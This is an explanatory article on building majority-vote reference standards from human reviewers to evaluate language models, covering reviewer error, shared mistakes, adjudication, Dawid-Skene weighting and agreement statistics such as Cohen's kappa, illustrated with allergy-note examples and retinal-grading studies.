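# Using a majority vote of human reviewers as the reference standard for language models, and how reviewer error and disagreement distort the measured error rate

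## What a majority-vote reference is and what a measured error means

A majority-vote reference is an answer key made by having several people label the same texts separately and keeping, for each text, the label that more than half of them chose. Researchers use these keys to test language models on tasks like sorting messages by subject or finding diagnoses in hospital records. They count an error wherever the model's label differs from the majority's, and report the share of labels that differ as the model's error rate.

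In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (2026), for example, three experts rated exam questions independently, and any rating that at least two shared became the standard for evaluating three language models. Where all three differed, the researchers took the lower rating. They chose a vote over a formal consensus procedure to compare the models with independent judgments. Papers also refer to reviewers as annotators, raters, graders or observers.

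### Why the key comes from people

An evaluator can check some kinds of model output without asking anyone, for example by running a program's tests or checking a sum. But to check whether a model is right that a doctor's note records a drug allergy, somebody has to read the note. Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, described the same difficulty for earlier medical software: often nobody knows the appropriate response, or no simple appropriate response exists. They proposed using clinical experts, who can judge the system's output directly, serve as a comparison for its performance, or do the task themselves so that the evaluator can combine their answers into a standard. A majority vote is one way to combine those answers.

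The reference standard is the set of labels that an evaluator treats as correct. The term comes from medical testing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) equates it with what AI researchers call "ground truth". Another common name is "gold standard".

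The FDA leaves it to opinion and practice in each field to decide which method is the "best available", and accepts that some reference standards are wrong for a non-negligible share of patients. It also treats the rule for combining several results as part of the standard. For a vote, the number of reviewers and the threshold they must reach therefore help define what "correct" means in a given study.

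### From chest films to crowdsourced labels

The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy was already using a vote of this kind in the 1940s. His 1947 paper, *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, compared four kinds of chest X-ray for finding tuberculosis. About 1,200 people at a veterans' institution had all four, and five expert readers independently interpreted every set of films. The readers turned out to be a bigger problem than the films. On the full-size film, the usual standard, one reader called 50 people positive and another called 100. When one reader went through those films twice, the first reading missed 22% of the cases called positive on the second. With this reader alone as the standard, the other three film types seemed to miss between 24% and 30% of cases.

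Yerushalmy then replaced the single reader with what the paper calls "group opinion". A person counted as positive if at least three of the five readers said so on the full-size film, and 61 people met this standard. Another film type missed one of these people if at least three readers called that person negative on it. Each of the other film types missed 10% of the 61. Much of the films' apparent weakness had come from the inconsistency of a single reader.

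The same paper warns that whoever names one method as the standard assumes it is always correct, and so delays recognition of any better method. This applies just as well to language models. According to Lysen's *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, people began to see expert X-ray readers as fallible observers during these years, and reports of the readers' unreliable performance prompted researchers in many countries to investigate.

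Language researchers faced the same problem when they began to build large labelled datasets. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene as the seminal work on labels from multiple reviewers. The method estimates the true labels and each reviewer's reliability together. Online marketplaces for small paid tasks later made it cheap to recruit many reviewers. The UKP corpus, for example, contains more than 25,000 sentences on topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. Seven workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked each sentence as an argument for the topic, an argument against it or no argument.

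### Measured error and true error

Suppose three reviewers each read the same 1,000 clinical notes and decide whether each note records a drug allergy. Three yes/no votes always produce a majority, either three to none or two to one, and the majority's answer is the reference standard. A language model answers the same question about the same notes and differs from the majority on 120 of them. The measured error is the share of items on which the model differs from the reference standard, here 12%.

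A hospital considering the model would care instead about the true error, which is the share of notes on which the model differs from the answer that careful reading under the task's definitions supports. We can't tell from the 12% whether the model or the majority vote was right about the 120 notes.

"Careful reading" means that the true answer depends on the text, not the patient. If a note records a penicillin allergy that the patient outgrew years ago, the right answer for that note is still yes. Researchers who test models on clinical text often state this explicitly. *Who labels best?* (2026) compares ways to label scan reports on blood clots in the lung, and its reference standard concerns the wording of the report, not the diagnosis on the scan. The phrase "under the task's definitions" is needed because some notes have no settled answer without a rule on what counts as an allergy.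 Chew and colleagues allow that the true label may differ between reviewers for hate speech and other value-laden subjects, which makes a single true error hard to define.

### Precision, recall and specificity

An error rate lumps missed allergies together with invented ones, so evaluators of yes/no tasks usually report further figures. These start from four counts. When the model answers yes, that is a true positive if the reference also has yes and a false positive if the reference has no. When the model answers no, that is a true negative if the reference also has no and a false negative if the reference has yes. From these:

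- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that the reference confirms. Recall is the share of the reference's yes answers that the model also labels yes, and specificity is the share of the reference's no answers that the model also labels no. Medical researchers use the term "sensitivity" for recall, as Yerushalmy did in 1947.

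A study of Spanish cancer records shows why recall is useful alongside the overall error rate. Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, had five physicians check 250 reports, 50 each, for 14 conditions and habits, and gave the same reports to two OpenAI models in early 2024. One senior specialist, rather than a vote, set the reference by reviewing the reports and settling the differences between the physicians and GPT-4. Against this reference, the physicians got 76 of 3,500 yes/no answers wrong, an error rate of about 2%. The rate is low because most conditions are absent from most reports, so most answers are correct noes. But 64 of the 76 errors were misses, and the reference listed only 569 conditions, so the physicians missed about one in nine, a recall of 88.8%. GPT-4 missed 18,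 a recall of 96.8%.

With more than two labels, evaluators compute precision and recall for each label and then average them, and the kind of average can change the result considerably. Rahman, Pechmann and Harris (2026), in *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, sorted messages from people trying to quit into 25 categories, one of which, "off-topic", made up more than half the data. They combined precision and recall in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). One version of their model, a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, had an F1 score of 0.86 when categories were weighted by size and 0.72 when they were weighted equally.

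In these formulas, "true" and "false" mean only "same as the reference" and "different from the reference", so changing the reference can change every figure even when the output stays the same. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured this effect on a six-language benchmark for finding personal information in text. They scored one fixed set of labels against the benchmark's official key and then against a fresh labelling by experts. The F1 score fell from 91.62 to 86.67 on a 100-point scale, entirely because the reference had changed. The size of the drop is weak evidence about other benchmarks, because the fixed labels came from a human reviewer, not a model, and the official key often copied that reviewer's answers.

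### The four possible outcomes

For a yes/no item, the model is right or wrong and so is the reference, which makes four combinations.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Both right (match) | Reference fault (mismatch) |
| **Model wrong** | Model fault (mismatch) | Shared error (match) |

When a note records an allergy, a model fault occurs if the majority voted yes and the model answered no. A reference fault occurs if the majority voted no and the model answered yes, though the mismatch still counts as an error by the model. A shared error occurs if both answered no, and the model's answer then counts as correct.

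An evaluator who computes an ordinary score can count only matches and mismatches. In the allergy example, the 120 mismatches are an unknown mixture of model faults and reference faults, and the 880 matches may include shared errors. The measured error is the model faults plus the reference faults, whereas the true error is the model faults plus the shared errors. The evaluator can't work out the number of model faults from the counts of matches and mismatches alone.

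The FDA likewise notes that two diagnostic tests can agree and both be wrong, and that when they disagree, the new one isn't necessarily wrong. It therefore reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. For other comparisons, it wants the same calculations reported as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Few papers on language models make this distinction.

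*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that the usual analysis assumes the reference is 100% accurate and counts every disagreement as an error by the test. In one of its examples, an early study of chest scans for COVID-19 used a single laboratory test as the reference and found that the scans had a specificity of only 25%. But the laboratory test can be negative early in the disease, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms were probably in patients who did have COVID-19.

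Reference errors are not rare in language data either. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) reread the mismatches between two OpenAI models and the UKP labels on a sample of 200 sentences about the minimum wage. The model was right and the human label wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 mismatches and 10 of o3-mini's 35. In five other mismatches, one for GPT-4o and four for o3-mini, both the model and the label were wrong and a third label was correct. This cannot happen with yes/no items, where two wrong answers are always the same.

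If GPT-4o were given credit where the reference was at fault, its accuracy would rise from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call this conclusion premature because nobody had reread the sentences on which the model and the label agreed. They suspect that the two are very rarely both wrong on these sentences, which are probably easier, but they give no estimate.

Notes that mislead a model may also mislead people. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (2026), a model failed on eight notes, and at least one of two human reviewers had also made an error on four of them. This overlap does not establish that the model and the reviewers gave the same wrong answer.

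### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

A reviewer may miss the relevant passage. For example, a long note might have an empty allergy field on the first page and the words "rash with penicillin" in a nurse's entry near the end. If two of the three reviewers stop reading before that entry and vote no, the majority is wrong because of overlooked text.

All three reviewers may also read the same line and interpret it differently. If a note says "Codeine makes her sick", a reviewer who counts any bad reaction to a drug as an allergy will record one, while a reviewer who counts only immune reactions will record a side effect. The vote on this note is more unstable than wrong, because another three reviewers might well have voted the other way.

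Both things happened among the Spanish physicians. Wals Zurita and colleagues found that the physicians missed explicitly mentioned conditions more often than the models did, and attributed this to distraction or fatigue. The physicians also recorded only 15 of the 39 kidney disease cases in the reference, but some of them did not regard kidney stones as a relevant kidney disease, and their instructions did not settle the matter. Such differences in interpretation may be common even among trained reviewers. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026), the researchers corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, and attributed many of the corrections to disagreement about definitions rather than oversight.

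Rereading is enough to settle the penicillin note, but the codeine note also requires somebody to decide whether an intolerance counts as an allergy.

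## Choosing reviewers and turning their votes into labels

To build a majority-vote reference for the 1,000 allergy notes, an evaluator first has to decide how many reviewers to hire, what training they need and how much of each other's work they may see. The reviewers need a written rule for cases like the codeine note. The evaluator also needs a rule for notes where the vote gives no clear answer.

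### How many reviewers, and how expert

Expert panels in medical research usually have two or three members. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel decided each patient's diagnosis. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 46% used two members and 29% used three, and the largest panel had nine. Two reviewers can tie, so a simple majority vote on a yes/no question needs at least three, and preferably an odd number.

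Suppose that each reviewer gets 10% of the notes wrong and that their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's error on a note says nothing about whether another reviewer also erred. The majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err. The chance that one particular pair errs while the third reviewer is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, which makes 2.7%, and all three err together on another 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of notes. For any individual error rate e:

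wrong majority of three = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With five reviewers, at least three must err for the majority label to be wrong, and the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.86%. On 1,000 notes, a single reviewer would leave about 100 wrong labels, three would leave 28 and five would leave 9. Going from one reviewer to three takes 2,000 more readings and removes 72 errors, while going from three to five takes another 2,000 and removes only 19.

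This arithmetic assumes equally good reviewers. If a specialist who errs on 2% of notes votes alongside two novices who each err on 20%, the novices can outvote the specialist, and the majority is wrong on 4.6% of notes, more than twice the specialist's rate. The experts who took part in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* generally thought the quality of a panel's members more important than their number, and considered three members enough.

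Qualified reviewers can still be inconsistent, though. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) used retinal photographs that ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded on a five-point scale. Different doctors agreed on an image only 55.4% of the time, and doctors who later regraded an image gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

For some tasks, many cheap reviewers can replace a few expensive ones. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), compared trained students with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both groups chose the dictionary definition that matched a word's use in a sentence. The students' labels cost $0.70 per sentence, and most sentences had only one. A label that combined the answers of up to 25 online workers cost $0.33. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence that a student's answer carried more information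 than an online worker's. But they admitted only workers with a long record of approved tasks, and any fluent reader can attempt this kind of work. Most untrained workers might misread clinical abbreviations, and adding more of them wouldn't help much.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which concerns yes/no questions with a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions: every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

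Now suppose that every reviewer gets the same 4% of the allergy notes wrong, perhaps because the allergy appears at the end of a long medication table that none of them reads to the end. Each reviewer is still wrong on 10% of notes overall, so each must be wrong on 6.25% of the remaining notes, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. If errors on these remaining notes are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 1.12% of them. Over all the notes, the majority is wrong on 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0112 = 0.051, or about 5.1%.

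| Reviewers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, all fail together on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 4.04% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the figure in the last column below 4%. Three fully independent reviewers would bring it slightly below 4% even if each erred on 12% of notes. An evaluator who can afford two more reviewers may therefore gain more by spending the money on making the first three less alike.

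The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent theorem that allows for cases where the circumstances mislead everybody. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at roughly the share of cases where the evidence supports the right answer. In the allergy example, that share is 96%.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The encyclopedia attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, or noise and heat in the room. When people label text, the text itself is a common cause. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that full independence would require a reviewer's errors to depend on neither the true label nor the contents of the text. Long or badly written notes break this condition because they are harder for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention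 that reviewers marking names in a collection of news texts tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones.

An evaluator can still remove some of the causes that lead reviewers to make the same mistake. Reviewers can work separately, come from different clinics or professions, and read the notes in different orders so that they don't all reach the same note when tired. They should also label without seeing a model's answer. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), participants labelling vehicles in photographs of Indian traffic started from existing labels and changed about 7% of them. We can't tell from this figure how many of the rest were right and how many the participants had simply accepted. If the starting labels come from the model under test, its mistakes can enter the reference standard as errors that reviewers share.

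### Written definitions and practice items

Passonneau and Carpenter describe the usual way to develop a task's definitions. The evaluator designs the task, writes guidelines, has two or more people label a sample independently, measures how much they agree, and revises the guidelines until the agreement is good enough. In the allergy project, the codeine note would probably come up in the first sample. The evaluator could then add a sentence such as "Count a reaction as an allergy only if the note calls it one or describes a rash, swelling or trouble breathing."

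Vague definitions can cause disagreement that looks like careless reviewing. For the verb "meet", the trained students and the online workers systematically chose different dictionary senses on 19% of sentences. The students chose "fill or meet a want or need", while the workers most often chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's editors later removed the sense the workers preferred. Adding more reviewers could not have settled which of two nearly identical senses was correct.

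Before reviewers' answers count, the evaluator can use practice items to check whether they understand the definitions. The students labelled 50 practice sentences for each word and discussed them with one of the dictionary's designers. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, an Egyptian study of retinal photographs, required all graders to complete an online course and pass its final exam. The evaluator should keep practice items out of the final test set, because reviewers who have discussed an item no longer judge it independently.

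Some projects also monitor reviewers during the work. Passonneau and Carpenter compared each online worker's labels with the current majority, warned those who did very badly, and blocked five of 228, one only temporarily. This catches people who click at random, but it can also penalise a careful reviewer who finds what the others miss. Occasionally testing reviewers on notes whose answers somebody has already checked closely would avoid this problem.

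### Ties, abstentions and three or more categories

Four reviewers can tie on a yes/no question, and so can three if one abstains. Software may then break the tie by an arbitrary rule. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven language models rather than from people, breaks ties by alphabetical order. If the labels were "absent" and "present", every tie would become "absent".

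An evaluator can choose that outcome on purpose. In one of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the panel treated the disease as absent when its members disagreed. The evaluator could also ask another reviewer, mark a note positive if any reviewer did, or keep the full distribution of votes. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the model's results.

Another option is to drop the disputed items. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied how people find factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, and it left passages out of its reference standard when adjudicators disagreed about them. This avoids forcing a label on a disputed passage, but the remaining passages are probably easier than what a model will encounter in use.

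Reviewers need a "can't tell" option for notes that are cut off or illegible, or they have to guess. The guidelines should limit its use. The Egyptian graders, for example, could reject a photograph if they were unable to assess more than a third of it. The evaluator must also decide how to count a majority when reviewers abstain. One yes and two abstentions produce a yes if only the votes cast count, but no label if two of the three reviewers must agree.

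With three or more categories, three reviewers can give three different answers. Suppose there are five categories, each reviewer errs independently on 10% of items, and the errors fall evenly on the four wrong categories. Two reviewers who err on the same item will usually choose different wrong labels. The vote is wrong on 0.74% of items and gives no majority on another 2.1%. For ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe, the evaluator can take the middle grade of the three.

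Larger groups can do well on such tasks even if their members are often wrong. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that, with L categories and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the most popular label converges on the right one as reviewers are added, as long as their average accuracy is above 1/L. With five categories, a large enough group could therefore find the right label even if its members were right only slightly more than 20% of the time. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. For example, some of Passonneau and Carpenter's workers overused the most common sense of "help". If most reviewers favour the same wrong category for an item, adding votes makes that category more likely to win.

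### Discussion and senior tie-breakers

A vote ignores the reasons behind each answer. If only one of three reviewers finds the nurse's entry "rash with penicillin", that reviewer is outvoted. In a discussion, the same reviewer could point to the entry, and the others would probably change their answers. Discussion to consensus therefore improves on a vote most clearly when errors come from overlooked text and at least one reviewer has found it. On the codeine note, everyone has already read the relevant words, and the most persuasive or most senior reviewer may simply decide the answer.

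*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses* describes a panel that used a facilitator to make sure every member could speak, but one member still felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion. The paper also cites earlier work in which a majority of individual judgments was about as accurate as a forced consensus, so the extra meetings don't always improve accuracy.

Reviewers can also discuss items without meeting. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, three radiologists first labelled each image alone. Where they disagreed, they took turns, in random order, relabelling the image and leaving anonymous comments. After at most two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. A disputed image could take up to nine readings instead of three, but the radiologists didn't have to find a common time, and nobody could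 defer to a colleague because of their reputation.

Having two reviewers read every note and a senior reviewer settle their disagreements takes less work than a vote of three and produces fewer wrong labels. Two reviewers who independently err on 10% of yes/no notes disagree on 18% of them. If a third, equally good reviewer reads only those notes, the final labels are the same as in a vote of three, with 2.8% wrong, but the work falls from 3 readings per note to an average of 2.18. If the third person is a senior reviewer who errs on only 2%, the share of wrong labels drops to about 1.4%, mostly from the 1% of notes on which both original reviewers made the same mistake. The Egyptian study used a more cautious version, in which three graders read every photograph and a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever they were not unanimous.

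This arrangement beats a plain vote if the senior reviewer is more accurate on the disputed notes. However, one person's habits then shape the labels of all the hard cases. For example, a senior reviewer who counts every side effect as an allergy will label the disputed notes that way. It helps if the senior reviewer reads each note before seeing the other labels.

Discussion and tie-breaking are both forms of adjudication, a later, closer examination that settles an item's label. Evaluators usually adjudicate only the items on which the first reviewers disagreed, so they miss errors that all the reviewers made. With three independent reviewers, 27% of the allergy notes produce a split vote, and perfect adjudication of these notes would leave only 0.1% of all labels wrong. But if the reviewers all fail together on 4% of notes, about 4% of labels remain wrong even after perfect adjudication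 of the split votes.

Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts separately adjudicate the same 114 passages, and the experts agreed on 81%. Pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 passages. If only one person had adjudicated each passage, these disagreements would have gone unnoticed. Only 36% of the medical studies in Bertens and colleagues' review reported how the panel handled disagreements.

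### Weighting reviewers by estimated reliability

Another approach gives more influence to better reviewers. The difficulty is to identify them when nobody has a correct answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, managed this from the answers alone, with patient histories taken by several doctors in mind. For a labelling task, the procedure usually runs as follows:

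1. Give every item provisional label probabilities from the votes. Two yes votes and one no vote make yes 67% likely.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Use them to estimate how common each label is and how often each reviewer answers yes or no when the true label is yes, and when it is no.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each item its most probable label.

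For three reviewers, the calculation in step 3 is:

probability of label k ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × θ₃(k)

Here π(k) is how common label k is, and θ₁(k) is the probability that reviewer 1 would give the answer they gave if the true label were k. The other two θ terms are the corresponding probabilities for reviewers 2 and 3. The evaluator divides the result for each label by the total across labels so that the results add up to 1.

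Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which accounting for each reviewer's error rates overturns a majority. Applied to the allergy notes, their example assumes that 20% of notes record an allergy. Reviewers 1 and 2 vote "yes" and reviewer 3 votes "no". If the true label is "yes", these three votes have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. If it is "no", the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "no". "No" therefore has a probability of 89%, despite losing the vote two to one. This is partly because allergies are rare, but "no" would still have a probability of 66% if both labels were equally common.

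Because the method gives each reviewer separate error rates for yes and no, it can use biased reviewers. Someone who says yes far too readily may be wrong often, but a no from that person is strong evidence. A single weight per reviewer would lose this information.

How much the Dawid–Skene method improves on a plain vote depends on how much the reviewers differ in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with twelve labellers, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With three labels per item, the majority was right on 81.2% of items and Dawid–Skene on 88.2%. When mediocre labellers replaced the two bad ones, the figures were 85.4% and 88.7%. *Aggregating MA*, a set of EACL conference slides, reports results on real text, where people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Dawid–Skene was about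 93% accurate, three points above the majority vote.

Dawid and Skene's method can do better or worse than a plain majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of each. If a few experts work among many people who answer at random, the experts have little effect on the vote, but the method can pick them out. If there are two types of item and each expert knows only one, the method does worse than the vote because it gives most of the weight to the experts in one type and mislabels items of the other.

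Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for allergy notes. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes reviewers' errors are independent given the true label. If all three reviewers miss the same allergies, their agreement makes them look reliable, and the algorithm assigns high probability to the wrong labels. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to let some items be harder than others. This makes the model more realistic, but it still can't recover an allergy that no reviewer reported.

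Weighting requires no extra readings, but the evaluator has to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person to estimate their error rates. It suits a large group of reviewers whose accuracy varies. With three similarly trained clinicians, a plain vote will probably do almost as well and is much easier to explain. Guan and colleagues tried a related method on their doctors' grades, and training an image classifier on the re-estimated labels lowered its error rate only from 23.83% to 23.74%.

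### Testing the vote against adjudication

The best-known comparison of a majority vote with adjudication used retinal photographs rather than text. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until all three agreed.

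After adjudication, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The individual specialists had originally found between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had found 88.1%. The vote missed 25 cases, and in 22 of them the majority had seen no retinopathy at all. It produced only ten false alarms among the other 1,603 images. Its overall error rate for moderate or worse disease was therefore 1.9%, even though it missed about one case in eight.

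These figures may make the majority vote look more accurate than it was. The same three specialists produced both the votes and the adjudicated grades, and they discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any image that all three had misjudged in the same way kept its wrong grade.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority found 83.8% of the moderate-or-worse cases. Across all severity grades, the majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 images. A retina specialist examined these images and assigned a likely cause to each difference. The most common cause, at 36%, was missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are among the earliest signs of the disease. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists usually mistook for disease. In 16%, the graders disagreed about whether a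 visible spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. These percentages don't apply to text, but missing a microaneurysm resembles overlooking a line in a long note, and the disagreement over spots is closer to the codeine problem.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of an image-recognition algorithm against both references. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

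| Version of the algorithm | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two earlier versions scored higher against the majority vote than against the adjudicated grades, so the total improvement looked smaller under the majority vote. The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the starting score as 0.934 instead of 0.942, which would make the improvement even larger.

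The choice of reference mattered more for mild disease. Higher-resolution images raised the algorithm's score from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was measured against the adjudicated grades, but seemed to improve it only slightly when it was measured against the majority vote. Microaneurysms may explain the difference, because one could occupy a single pixel or less at the original resolution, and human graders often missed them too. A researcher who relied on the vote might have concluded that higher resolution was hardly worth using.

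Adjudication took a lot of the specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it only for the test images and for 3,737 images used to tune the algorithm, equal to 0.22% of the number of training images. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had defined a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, too broadly. They had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol allowed only one. The specialists had to reassess every image that might show the condition, and the researchers excluded the original independent grades for it from the analysis.

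## Measuring agreement among reviewers and comparing the model with them

Once several reviewers have labelled the allergy notes, the evaluator can calculate how often they gave the same answers. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears to be for the two conclusions papers usually report it to support. One is that the labels are sound, which high agreement seems to suggest. The other is that a model is as good as a person if it agrees with the reviewers as often as they agree with each other.

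### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers gave the same label. Suppose two reviewers answered as follows on the 1,000 notes:

| | Reviewer 2: yes | Reviewer 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: yes** | 20 | 30 |
| **Reviewer 1: no** | 30 | 920 |

They agreed on 940 notes, or 94%. But both answered no for nearly every note, so they would have agreed on most of them even if each had picked the yes notes at random.

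Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer said yes to 50 notes, or 5%. If they had chosen these notes at random, both would have said yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of notes and no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. If each had said yes to half the notes and they had still disagreed on 60, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88.

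*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains that an evaluator can investigate a low kappa by calculating agreement separately for each answer. Positive agreement is the number of notes that both reviewers marked yes, divided by the average number that each marked yes. Here it is 20/50, or 40%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way for the noes, is 920/950, or 97%. When one reviewer reports an allergy, the other also reports it only 40% of the time. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, but percent agreement is still 94% because it averages positive and negative agreement, weighted by how often the reviewers gave each answer, and 95% of their answers were no.

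However, kappa also depends on how common the allergies are, even if the reviewers are equally skilled. Two reviewers who independently err on 10% of notes, whether or not the note records an allergy, will agree on 82% of notes in any collection. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the notes record an allergy and 0.25 if 5% do. The first counts as "substantial" agreement and the second as "fair" on a widely quoted scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without evidence for its cut-offs. Comparing kappas between datasets is therefore risky, and when a label is rare, evaluators should also report positive agreement.

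### Three or more reviewers

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. For larger groups, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa, which starts from the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each note. With three reviewers, all three pairs agree if the vote is unanimous, but only one pair agrees if it splits two to one.

Suppose three reviewers unanimously answer yes to 40 notes and no to 860. Two of them say yes to another 30, and only one says yes to the last 70. The average agreement between pairs of reviewers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 93.3%. Of the 3,000 labels, 250 are yes, or 8.3%, so chance agreement is 0.083² + 0.917² = 84.7%. Fleiss's kappa is therefore 0.56. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every note, but the labels can come from different people.

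A paper should also state how it defines agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that agreement in a group can mean how often all reviewers give the same answer, how often a majority does, or how often pairs of reviewers do. For the same 3,000 labels, agreement is 90% by the first definition, 100% by the second and 93.3% by the third.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

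alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In this example, alpha is also 0.56, because it differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small correction for the number of labels. Its advantage is that it can handle missing labels and different numbers of reviewers per item. With ordered categories, the evaluator can also treat confusing "mild" with "severe" as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

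### What agreement reveals about accuracy

These statistics measure agreement, not whether the reviewers are right. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes this distinction for Fleiss's kappa.

Shared mistakes even increase agreement. In the earlier example of three reviewers who each err on 10% of notes, any two agree on 82% of notes if their errors are independent. If all three miss the same allergies on 4% of notes, and each still errs on 10% overall, agreement between pairs rises to 88.8%, but the share of wrong majority labels also rises, from 2.8% to 5.1%. An evaluator who judged the two groups by their agreement would choose the group that produces the worse reference standard. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because careless work, vague definitions and reviewers who each overlook different passages can all produce it.

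Agreement does limit how accurate the reviewers can be, because when two of them disagree on an item with one right answer, at least one is wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, turned this into a formula. For K reviewers whose pairs agree on an average share A of items:

average reviewer accuracy ≤ √((1 + (K − 1) × A) / K)

For three reviewers who agree pairwise on 80% of items, this gives √(2.6/3) = 0.931, so their average accuracy is at most about 93%.

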